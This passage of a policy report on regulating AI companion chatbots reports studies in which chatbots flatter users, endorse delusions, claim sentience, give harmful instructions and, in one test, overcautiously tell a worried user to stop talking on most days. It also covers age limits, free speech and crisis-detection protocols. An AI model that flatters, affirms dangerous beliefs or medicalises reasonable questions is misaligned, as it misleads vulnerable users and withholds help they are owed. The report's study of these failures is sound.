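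Children's own reports give much lower figures. In eSafety's survey, 4% of teenagers who had used an assistant or companion said it had chatted with them about kissing or sex, and 3% said it had shared a sexual image or video. Most of these teenagers had used only assistants, which are usually better filtered, and some may not have wanted to admit to such conversations. The survey and the test also measure different things, so a failure that affects a small share of all young users can still be easy to trigger on a companion app.

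A better study would combine the two methods. Testers could try several services with the same fixed scripts, based on how teenagers talk to companions. Reviewers who don't know which service produced a reply could then judge whether it was harmful. Regulators could use the results to compare companies and repeat the test after each change to a model.

### The argument for excluding minors

The GUARD Act would exclude minors from AI companions in the US. As introduced, it would also impose fines of up to $100,000 on companies whose chatbots solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide. The argument for exclusion has four premises:

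1. Adolescents are still learning how relationships work and are easier to influence than adults.
2. Some of the harm comes from the simulated relationship, so filtering explicit messages can't remove it.
3. Filters fail, so minors who use companions will also encounter explicit material.
4. Minors lose little through exclusion, because they can still use assistants and tutors and talk to people.

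If all four are true, a ban protects minors from a serious risk at a low cost.

Fraser and colleagues support the claim about adolescents' development and call young people the clearest case for rules based on vulnerability. They also agree that dangerous patterns can develop even when no single message is forbidden, although researchers have not settled how often real dependence occurs. The Character.AI test is good evidence that filters fail, at least on that service in 2025.

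Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for under-18s supports the same conclusion. In October 2025 it announced that it would make the change by 25 November and offer minors other features, such as making stories and videos. eSafety dates the change in Australia to early 2026. The company made this decision even though it had already built a separate version for minors, with stricter classifiers, fewer characters and tools for parents. But it was also facing lawsuits over harm to minors, so the decision may reflect legal risk more than the limits of filters.

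The weakest premise is that minors lose little, because a ban that defines companions broadly could also take away the assistants they use for schoolwork. Some minors would look for substitutes, and the easiest to find may be small, poorly filtered services that ignore the ban. There they might encounter advice like Chub AI's to use a VPN.

### The argument for safer versions

According to Winkler Partners' *Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he was concerned that its broad language could deprive minors of AI's educational and social benefits. In his veto message, he added that young people need to learn to use AI safely because they will live with it as adults. He instead signed SB 243, which lets minors use companion chatbots with safeguards.

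ITIF also accepts that recent suicides and violence establish a need for regulation, and it argues that legislators should target documented harms without cutting children off from useful tools. Since families differ, it would leave many decisions to parents, who could use time limits, privacy settings and content filters. It commends the CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, for taking this approach. The bill would also let parents turn off rewards and push notifications.

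This argument holds only if minors benefit, designers can separate the benefits from the harms, and somebody makes sure they do. There is some evidence that minors benefit. In eSafety's survey, 85% of the children who had used an assistant or companion said it had at some point made them feel something positive, such as happy or reassured, and 47% said it had made them feel something negative. But feeling happy once is a low standard, and the survey combined assistants with companions, so it cannot show that children benefit from romantic companions in particular.

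Harms are easier to separate from benefits in some products than in others. A history tutor with a charming persona can still be a good tutor without any sexual content. A virtual girlfriend is designed to simulate romance, so it would still do that with a child even if its sexual content were removed.

Parental controls are the least reliable part of the proposal. They work only if parents know about the chatbot, and eSafety's researchers suspected that some do not. Teenagers who turn to a companion chatbot because of trouble at home may also have the parents least likely to set up the controls well.

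ITIF also advises legislators not to restrict content, but its proposed child flag would keep minors away from age-restricted material. In practice, therefore, it disagrees with the Australian codes mainly about who should check ages and how much material the law should restrict.

On the evidence so far, excluding minors from sexual and romantic companions is easier to justify than excluding them from every chatbot that offers friendship. The benefits of a simulated boyfriend for a 14-year-old are speculative, the failures are documented, and a provider can remove the romantic role while keeping the assistant. A ban on all companionship would also prohibit a chatbot that helps an isolated teenager practise conversation. For products like that, a rule that depends on independent test results would protect minors better than SB 243's requirement of reasonable measures, and would deprive them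 of less than a ban would.

### Free speech

The Woodhull Freedom Foundation (2024), an American group that defends sexual freedom, published a joint letter objecting to the draft Australian codes. The letter concerned lawful sexual expression online rather than chatbots. It argued that terms such as "high impact pornography" had no agreed meaning in Australia and asked the drafters to remove them. The registered codes still use a similar term but define it through the country's film classification system. They also require providers to consider freedom of expression when deciding which measures are reasonable.

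The codes let medium-risk services block sexual material for everyone instead of checking ages, and adults who use companions then lose fiction they can legally read. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* describes the restricted material as "lawful but awful". The loss is modest in a market with many providers, because an adult can usually find another service, but it grows if most of them block the material.

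In the US, courts can strike down a law that violates the First Amendment, which prevents government from restricting speech except in limited circumstances. The Supreme Court has given states much more freedom to keep sexual material from minors than violent material. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968) it let states ban the sale to minors of sexual material that adults may buy. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) it upheld, by six votes to three, a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check users' ages. But in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that the state has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed".

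These cases matter for chatbots only if a chatbot's output counts as speech. In the Florida lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, Character.AI's owner argued that the First Amendment protected the conversations. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, though she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question in that case.

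The company's position has some force because people choose the words that train and instruct a chatbot, and readers have their own rights regardless of who or what wrote the text. The counterargument is that no person chose the particular sentences the chatbot sent to Setzer, and that a law on companion chatbots regulates how a product behaves, much as a safety standard does. A court could accept parts of both arguments, for example by protecting a chatbot's account of a political dispute but not a design that makes it profess love to a child.

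If courts treat the output as speech, age checks for sexually explicit chatbots will be the easiest rules to defend, because *Ginsberg* and *Paxton* already support them. A state that barred minors from violent role-play would have to overcome *Brown*. The GUARD Act's ban would be harder to defend than a rule on explicit material, because it would also block minors' conversations that are neither sexual nor violent. Its supporters would need to persuade a court that the danger comes from the simulated relationship and that no narrower rule would address it.

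## Chatbots that affirm dangerous beliefs and plans

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him through the wall and that he has not slept for three nights. The chatbot could say that this sounds frightening, ask what he has noticed, and mention that there may be another explanation. That reply acknowledges his fear without confirming or rejecting his belief. If the chatbot instead says that he is right to trust his instincts and that people like that are dangerous, it endorses the belief. This is harmful affirmation, but a filter for explicit or violent material would not block it.

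Unlike ordinary agreement, harmful affirmation has no evidence behind it. If the man had found a camera pointing into his bedroom, it would be sensible to tell him he was right to worry. A chatbot cannot inspect the wall, so an honest reply usually has to leave open whether his worry is justified.

Dangerous instructions are a separate problem, because a chatbot can explain how to break into a neighbour's flat without endorsing any belief or plan. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a test built on simulated conversations, therefore scores the reinforcement of delusions and the enabling of harm separately. In one scenario, a user planned a cult disguised as a retreat. All the models did badly, and one gave clear instructions without detecting what they were for.

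The risk grows when a belief turns into a plan, for instance if the man says he will confront his neighbours with a knife. Fraser and colleagues cite the real case of Jaswant Chail, who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after conversations with a Replika chatbot that appeared to encourage him.

### Why models agree too readily

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the standard early account of sycophancy, found it in all five AI assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The paper traced part of it to the human ratings that developers use in training. When people compared two replies, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which one they preferred. Raters sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

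Training can turn people's slight preference for agreeable replies into a strong tendency in the chatbot. The developer trains a reward model like Chai's, but on people's choices between pairs of replies, then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. Suppose agreeable replies win 55% of comparisons in which the two replies are otherwise equally good. The usual formula, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), converts this win rate *p* into a score difference of about 0.2. Even with that small difference, a chatbot trained only to maximise its score would choose the agreeable reply every time, rather than 55% of the time. Developers counter this by limiting how much training can change the model and by rewarding other qualities, such as accuracy.

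OpenAI upset this balance in April 2025 and had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users too much. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Long conversations reinforce chatbots' habit of affirming what users say, probably because a model bases each reply on everything that came before, including its own earlier agreement. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) tried to correct models partway through conversations with simulated users. The models pushed back when told to be honest, but within a few turns they were affirming the user's claims again. They criticised the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them without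 the conversation, so they had the necessary knowledge. The tests were small and mostly used one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and Luthra has not tested whether the models reverted because their earlier agreement outweighed the brief correction.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a similar drift when users press a model about whether it is conscious. In one example, a user told the model Qwen that family members were worried, and it replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

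Stored memory can carry the agreement into later conversations. If the software saves the spying as a fact about the man, every later session starts from that premise. The evidence on memory is thinner, however. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

### What agreement does to people

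*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the best evidence on how sycophancy affects users. The researchers first gave 11 models three sets of messages and used another language model to judge whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned.

| Messages | Number | Human replies that endorsed the user | Model replies that endorsed the user |
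| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% higher than humans |
| Reddit posts whose author readers had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

Overall, Cheng and colleagues put the models' rate at 49% above that of humans. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, since a relative increase over the Reddit baseline of zero is undefined. The rate for advice excludes replies that took no clear side, which left only 885 replies for the typical model. The preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reports that other ways of counting gave the same pattern. It also shows that the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the *Science* figures do not describe the newest ones.

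The second part of the study consisted of three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. Each participant received either sycophantic replies or replies saying they were at fault, then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
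| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants trusted the sycophantic replies more, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more likely to want to use the chatbot again. A company that makes its chatbot more candid may therefore lose users to competitors that do not. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence on their judgement.

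The experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chat, according to the preprint, the comparison chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite rather than from flattery. The participants also discussed everyday quarrels in a single sitting, so the results do not show that a chatbot can give a healthy person a delusion.

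### Delusional spirals

In a delusional spiral, a user's messages and a chatbot's replies push a false belief further over many exchanges. The press often calls the result "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that this is not a recognised diagnosis and that researchers have not yet established that chatbots cause it. The reported cases have three main themes: a spiritual awakening, a conscious or godlike AI, and a romance the user believes is mutual.

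*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Many participants came from a support group, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how often chatbot conversations go wrong.

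*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) turned chat logs from 18 such users into a test for newer models. It uses 589 stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had behaved badly. Each model received the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. Another model then scored the reply for one of 16 behaviours. The table gives the share of replies that endorsed a delusion, in conversations chosen because the original chatbot had done so.

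| Company | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 36.7% | GPT-5.4: 1.2% |
| Google, larger models | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 59.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 32.1% |
| Google, smaller models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 47.7% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 61.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 11.9% | Claude Opus 4.7: 12.3% |
| xAI | Not tested | Grok 4.20: 62.3% |

OpenAI's improvement is very large, but one of Google's newer models did worse than its predecessor. The two Anthropic models differ in size, so their similar scores do not rule out progress by the company. Giving models more time to reason before answering made little difference. In some cases Qwen's reasoning justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play.

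Moore and colleagues estimate that 100 additional earlier messages raised even GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, with no clear effect on sycophancy. The original chatbots had endorsed delusions in 85.4% of these replies, far more than GPT-4o did in the rerun. Moore and colleagues expected a gap because they had picked the worst conversations, but add that ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions may also have contributed. If so, their test, which did not include memory systems, understates the risk in the real product.

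*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that develops more slowly. In late 2025, the researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user whose worries about online privacy grew into a belief that others were manipulating him. Four psychology students rated when each model began to treat the messages as a possible mental health problem. GPT-4o took 22 days. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did, and became more supportive as the user got worse. The user's messages stayed the same whatever the models replied, so the study could not show whether a better reply would have calmed him.

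Some 2026 models are much less likely than those of 2025 to tell the man that his neighbours are spying on him. Flattery has been harder to remove. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o but was still sycophantic and rarely challenged the user. Gubailovsky's Russian news report, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study of language models' known weaknesses. Nearly half of them had disappeared, on average within 16 months, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown.

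### The legal rules on flattery and affirmation

China has the broadest rule. Article 8 of its companion measures, in Latham & Watkins' translation, prohibits "excessively catering to users", inducing emotional dependency or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. The ban protects adults as well as minors, but only on services that offer ongoing emotional interaction. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or whose case is serious, faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). The maximum doubles if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm.

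New York's rule protects only minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Fox Rothschild identifies the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) as the bill that passed both houses. The bill prohibits replies to minors that "engage in flattery or sycophancy" but defines neither word. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Unlike New York's 2025 law, the bill covers any generative AI that converses in ordinary language and adapts its replies, which clearly includes ChatGPT.

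Other American officials have relied on warnings and existing law. Moore and colleagues report that in December 2025, 42 states sent a letter demanding that AI companies guard against sycophancy and "delusional outputs". Such letters create no new duties and depend on older consumer protection laws for their force. Eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026.

The other main laws have no rule on flattery. The table applies each law to a chatbot that agrees with a user who fears that the neighbours are spying on them, first for an adult and then for a 15-year-old.

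| Law | Rule on flattery | Adult | 15-year-old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's companion measures | Yes | Possibly covered | Probably covered, because content that may cause extreme emotions in minors is also banned |
| New York's 2026 law | Yes, for minors | Not covered | Covered if endorsing the fear counts as sycophancy |
| EU's AI Act | No | Covered only if it amounts to banned manipulation or exploitation | The same, with age as an additional ground |
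| Australia's codes | No | Not covered | Covered only if the chatbot encourages serious violence or self-harm |
| UK's Online Safety Act | No | Not covered | Not covered unless the chatbot is within the Act's scope and produces material it restricts |
| California's SB 243 | No | Not covered | Not covered |

Australia's new duty of care may eventually help, but its chatbot amendment concerns children's dependence, not false beliefs.

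### Testing the words

New York's wording covers some harmless replies and may miss dangerous ones. If a 15-year-old asks why the sky is blue and the chatbot begins with "What a brilliant question!", it is flattering her. If she says her neighbours are watching her and it replies, "Yes, they can probably hear you", it endorses a frightening belief without praising her, and a court would have to decide whether that is sycophancy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

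In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in only 1.2% of the relevant replies, but it gave the user positive affirmation in 61.7% of replies in the conversations chosen for that behaviour. A model could therefore be among the safest on delusions and still often break a literal ban on flattery.

The word "excessively" in China's measures leaves room for ordinary politeness, but the measures do not define when catering becomes excessive. It is also unclear from the translation whether a violation requires all three of catering, dependency and damaged relationships. If it does, a single reply that confirms the man's suspicions would probably be lawful, but weeks of such replies might break the rule if he also came to rely on the chatbot and cut off his family.

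Another problem is that neither rule depends on whether the chatbot had grounds for agreeing, and some people's neighbours do spy on them. A better definition would cover replies that present a dangerous belief as true without evidence, or that encourage the user to act on it. This would include the flat "yes" but not the compliment about the sky.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI addresses the same problem in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2025 the company added guidance for users who show signs of delusion or mania. A model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas, which is also how the two replies about the neighbours differ.

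OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, but the model should serve what people value, and treat their instructions as usually the clearest sign of what that is. Under this wording, the man's order to stop doubting him about the neighbours would not by itself decide how the model should respond. Honesty, care and harm minimisation would all be reasons not to tell him that the spying is real.

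OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance, because it expects more capable models to use judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. This may produce better replies to unusual messages, but outsiders will find it harder to show that a reply broke a specific rule. Fraser and colleagues, who examined the earlier version, called OpenAI's approach world-leading on unhealthy chatbot relationships but light on accountability and transparency. Users cannot enforce the Model Spec like a statute, and OpenAI can rewrite it at any time.

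### Can a regulator measure affirmation?

A regulator can measure how often a model affirms delusions much more reliably than it can prove that a particular reply did. DelusionEval's automated judge agreed with the majority of human labellers about 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. At that error rate, the judge's label on a single reply is weak evidence for a penalty of $25,000 per violation, but the judge is accurate enough to distinguish a model that endorses delusions in 1% of replies from one that does so in 60%.

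However, test conditions can change the result. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* documents differences between ChatGPT's chat interface and its developer interface, and between tests of the same model at different times. A regulator should therefore test the product people use, with its memory switched on, in conversations of hundreds of messages, and repeat the test after updates. It should also keep some test conversations secret so companies cannot train their models on them.

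Cheng and colleagues propose behavioural audits before release. California has taken a similar step, although not specifically for sycophancy. ABC News reports that a law signed in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and undergo an independent audit. An audit could set a maximum rate for endorsing delusions, so that courts would not have to judge each flattering reply.

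### Would such a rule make chatbots cold or preachy?

A rule against affirming dangerous beliefs could harm users if companies responded by treating every worry as a symptom. In the 30-day test by Sterna and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 began to do this on day 3. The user had said only that he had slept badly and kept thinking about being watched through his devices, and had asked whether companies could track people closely enough to influence them. The question was reasonable, since companies do track people, but the model advised him to stop talking to it. It gave that advice on 28 of the 30 days. Sterna and colleagues call this premature medicalisation. A frightened person who gets such a reply may move to a more agreeable chatbot.

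But a chatbot can disagree without being cold. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a warm, informal tone had no significant effect on participants' judgement of who was in the right. The harm came from what the reply endorsed, so a company can change what its chatbot endorses and keep the friendly tone. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to this in the 30-day test by combining emotional support with frequent advice to take a break from the chatbot. This result is tentative because the raters often disagreed about how supportive replies were. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes another approach, in which software scores how delusional the user's latest message is and passes the score to the model. This reduced reinforcement of delusions in simulated conversations, and it could let a chatbot be more careful with a few users while staying relaxed with most.

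In New York's bill, the clauses around the ban on flattery are more likely to make chatbots cold than the ban itself. One prohibits unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response, so a chatbot might not ask a teenager who describes spying neighbours whether she feels safe at home. Another prohibits using information about her mental health or other personal matters from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. This would stop stored memory from reinforcing a delusion, but it would also prevent the chatbot from detecting that her fears had grown over a month.

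A broad rule against affirming unproven beliefs would create a problem for the many people whose religious or spiritual beliefs a chatbot cannot verify. Psychiatrists generally do not count a belief as a delusion if it is normal in the person's culture or religion. Legislators could avoid this problem by limiting the rule to beliefs and plans that put someone in danger. A chatbot could then discuss prayer in a believer's own terms, but it could not tell a man who hears God's voice in the wall to attack his neighbours.

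## What a chatbot must do when a user is in crisis

Suppose a woman who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for months writes that her family would be better off without her. A full crisis protocol handles such a message in six steps. Software detects the danger. The chatbot changes its reply, for example by dropping a role-play and asking whether she is safe. It refers her to a helpline. If the signs are severe or keep coming back, the provider escalates the conversation, possibly to a trained employee. The provider may then tell her parent or a contact she has named, or call the emergency services. It also records the event to check later whether the protocol worked.

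Most of the laws require detection and referral and leave the provider to decide whether to involve anyone else.

### What each law requires

| Law | Help for the user | Contact with other people | Reporting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oregon | Helpline referral, then further intervention if the user continues | Not required | Public yearly count of referrals |
| Colorado | Referral to a crisis service, and escalation for repeated or severe signs | Not required | Annual report to the attorney general from July 2027 |
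| California | Referral to a crisis service | Not required | Annual report to a state office from July 2027 |
| Australia's codes | Crisis and mental health information | Not required | Compliance report if eSafety asks, from March 2027 |
| China's companion measures | Calming replies and encouragement to seek help, then intervention if life is at risk | Guardian or emergency contact | Safety assessment that covers crisis response |
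| EU's AI Act | Nothing specific | Not required | Nothing specific |
| UK's Online Safety Act | Nothing specific | Not required | Nothing specific |

All twelve American state laws on companion chatbots require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and referring users to help. According to Tobey and colleagues, the laws usually make the protocol a condition for offering the chatbot in the state, so a company that offers one without a protocol can break the law before anyone is harmed. Several laws extend the protocol to other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence towards others.

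The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets a clinical standard. The chatbot must give the user contact details and a link for 988, the national suicide and crisis lifeline. If the provider identifies the user as under 25, the chatbot may offer a youth helpline instead. If the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after that, the provider must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what the chatbot does next, so repeating the same phone number would probably not be enough.

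Colorado and Georgia also require escalation procedures for users with repeated or severe signs of crisis. Escalation may happen without a person taking over. Oregon's statute describes further intervention by the chatbot itself, and Colorado's draft rules list human review as something a provider might describe in its annual report, which implies that it is optional.

Those draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), also define what counts as repeated or severe. The signs must either recur throughout a person's use of the service or reflect a heightened risk according to an "evidence-based method". The rules' examples include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the ninth question of the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire. Both score a person's answers to set questions.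 Applying them to chat logs would be a new use, and a provider would have to show that its software reaches similar ratings without asking the questions.

A provider can recognize recurring signs only if it keeps some record of earlier conversations. Colorado's draft would turn off memory of past sessions by default on minors' accounts but let providers keep the minimum data needed to safeguard a minor. New York's 12-hour limit on using minors' mental health information is much more restrictive.

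### What providers have to report

Oregon's law requires providers to publish their protocol. By 31 December each year, they must also publish the number of referrals they made in the previous calendar year, so figures for the law's first year may not appear until December 2028. From 1 July 2027, California's SB 243 requires providers to report a similar count to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

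A count of referrals is hard to interpret alone, because a rise from 10,000 to 20,000 could reflect more users, more distress among users, or a more sensitive detector. Colorado's draft would therefore also require providers to report the total number of conversations and the share of referrals that went to users who had actually expressed suicidal thoughts or a risk of self-harm. Providers would also have to describe how they tell real danger from figures of speech, how they measure their failures, and when they contact the police. The attorney general could demand the underlying records within 30 days.

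The Colorado statute requires annual reports from 1 July 2027, and the state must publish them, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026). The details depend on the final rules. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gave the public until at least 26 October 2026 to comment on the draft rules, which are planned to take effect on 1 January 2027. The draft still needed work because it required the first report by 1 July 2027 but also required that report to cover all of 2027.

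### Crisis duties outside the United States

Australia's codes require companion chatbots to provide suitable crisis and mental health information and services. A company that disobeys a direction to comply risks a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The duty addresses eSafety's finding that three of the four services it examined, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, did not refer users to such help. Nomi and Chub AI also had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation, so nobody at either company had the job of taking over a conversation. A helpline message costs almost nothing to add, and the fact that three services still lacked one is a good argument for making it compulsory.

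China's measures are the only ones in the table that require a provider to contact someone other than the user. The law firm City-Yuwa (2026) published a Japanese translation of the full text. Article 12 requires providers to collect necessary information from users, such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Under Article 13, if a user's emotions swing to extremes, the chatbot must produce calming content and encourage the person to seek help. If a user clearly shows signs of suicide, self-harm or another threat to life, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact.

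The duty to make contact covers adults too, and it applies when a user faces or has just suffered a major financial loss. It could help a pensioner who tells her companion chatbot that she is about to send her savings to a stranger.

The December 2025 draft of the measures would have triggered human intervention when users were in distress, according to Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’*. The final text requires providers to take necessary measures, such as offering help, but does not say that a person must take over the conversation.

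Neither the EU nor the UK has a specific crisis duty for companion chatbots. The EU's AI Act imposes only the transparency duties on them that Fraser and colleagues describe. The UK's Online Safety Act restricts material that encourages suicide on chatbots within its scope, but does not require a companion app to detect distress or offer a helpline. A chatbot that changed the subject when a user mentioned suicide would probably not break either law.

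### How often an alert would be right

The most useful figures for judging how a detector would perform come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

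Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, because users express suicidal thoughts so rarely that small differences in measurement matter a great deal.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of those 1.2 million people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would miss 60,000 people, correctly flag 1.14 million and wrongly flag about 8 million, so only about one alert in eight would be correct.

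The share of alerts that are correct is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of users at risk, *s* is the share of them the detector catches, and *f* is the share of other users it wrongly flags. Because *p* is so small here, the share of correct alerts depends almost entirely on *f*. Even if a detector caught every person at risk, only 13% of its alerts would be correct if it wrongly flagged 1% of other users. The next table keeps the detection rate at 95% and changes only the rate of false alarms.

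| Other users wrongly flagged | People wrongly flagged each week | Share of alerts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8 million | 12% |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | 59% |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | 93% |

The lower rates are harder to achieve than they look because a detector usually checks messages one at a time. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, a user who sends 100 messages a week has about a 1% chance of a false alarm each week. The chance would be much higher for people who talk to a companion for hours every day.

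OpenAI accepts some false alarms so that its detector misses fewer people. However, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that the company's software sometimes failed to block content because it rated the content as less serious than it was.

A provider could score close to 100% on Colorado's proposed accuracy figure by referring only users who state a plan outright, while missing everyone who hints at one. The regulator would also need to know how many people the detector misses, which is hard to learn from real conversations. In the example above, the detector should have caught about one in 13,000 unflagged users, so reviewers would have to read the chats of thousands of people to find a single case. Testing the detector on conversations with known answers would take less work and expose far fewer private messages.

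### Automatic calls to parents or police

An alert that is right one time in eight is good enough for showing a helpline number but not for calling the police. If every alert in the example led to a call, one company would send emergency services around the world about 8 million mistaken calls a week.

Having people review every alert would not be practical either. At five minutes each, 9.1 million weekly alerts would take about 19,000 full-time reviewers. A provider would first have to narrow them down with a second automated check, perhaps a slower and more capable model that reads the whole conversation. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the correct alerts and only 2% of the false ones. About 1.2 million alerts would remain, and 87% of them would be right. But about 160,000 people a week would still be wrongly flagged, and the two checks together would miss 174,000 people at risk. The real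 result would probably be worse, because a dark joke that wrongly triggers the first check may well trigger the second.

Even a correct alert does not mean that someone is in immediate danger. OpenAI's figure covers potential planning or intent, and many people who express such thoughts need someone to talk to rather than emergency help. Contacting a parent or the police therefore requires a much higher threshold than a referral, and a trained person who has read the conversation should make that decision.

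OpenAI's practice is roughly in line with this. According to Just Security, OpenAI's systems and trained reviewers may notify linked parents in cases of acute distress and, rarely, law enforcement. China's duty also begins only when the danger is clear, but a Chinese provider that detects such danger must make contact. Providers may therefore be tempted to make their detectors less sensitive. Article 13 limits this temptation by also requiring them to identify risks to users promptly.

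### How well chatbots answer

Detecting the danger does not help much if the reply is poor. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky each question was. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions with the highest risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those with the lowest. Between the extremes, the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between levels of risk. Each question was asked with no earlier conversation, which is close to the easiest setting for a chatbot.

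Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski (2025) used a more realistic design in *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*. They sent 29 chatbots a series of messages based on the Columbia scale, in which an invented user's risk gradually increased. None met the full standard for an adequate response, and 48% failed a relaxed version. The chatbots often failed to give correct emergency contact details, the part of a protocol that referral laws address most directly.

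In October 2025, OpenAI compared an updated GPT-5 with earlier models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its own tests showed a clear improvement during the year.

| Test | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
| --- | --- |
| Clinicians' ratings, 630 responses | 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
| Automated scoring, more than 1,000 difficult conversations | 91% met OpenAI's standard, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5 |
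| Estimate from real use | 65% fewer responses that fell short of the standard |

OpenAI chose the test conversations because models were likely to fail them, so the 91% does not mean that one in eleven ordinary conversations goes wrong. The 65% figure is harder to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the rate it started from. Both figures measure agreement with OpenAI's own standard. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with each other about what counted as a good reply only 71% to 77% of the time.

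These results apply to a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and they do not carry over to other companies' models. DelusionEval and other 2026 tests of newer models on delusional conversations found very large differences between providers. A regulator would need a similar comparison of how chatbots, including small companion apps, respond to suicidal users.

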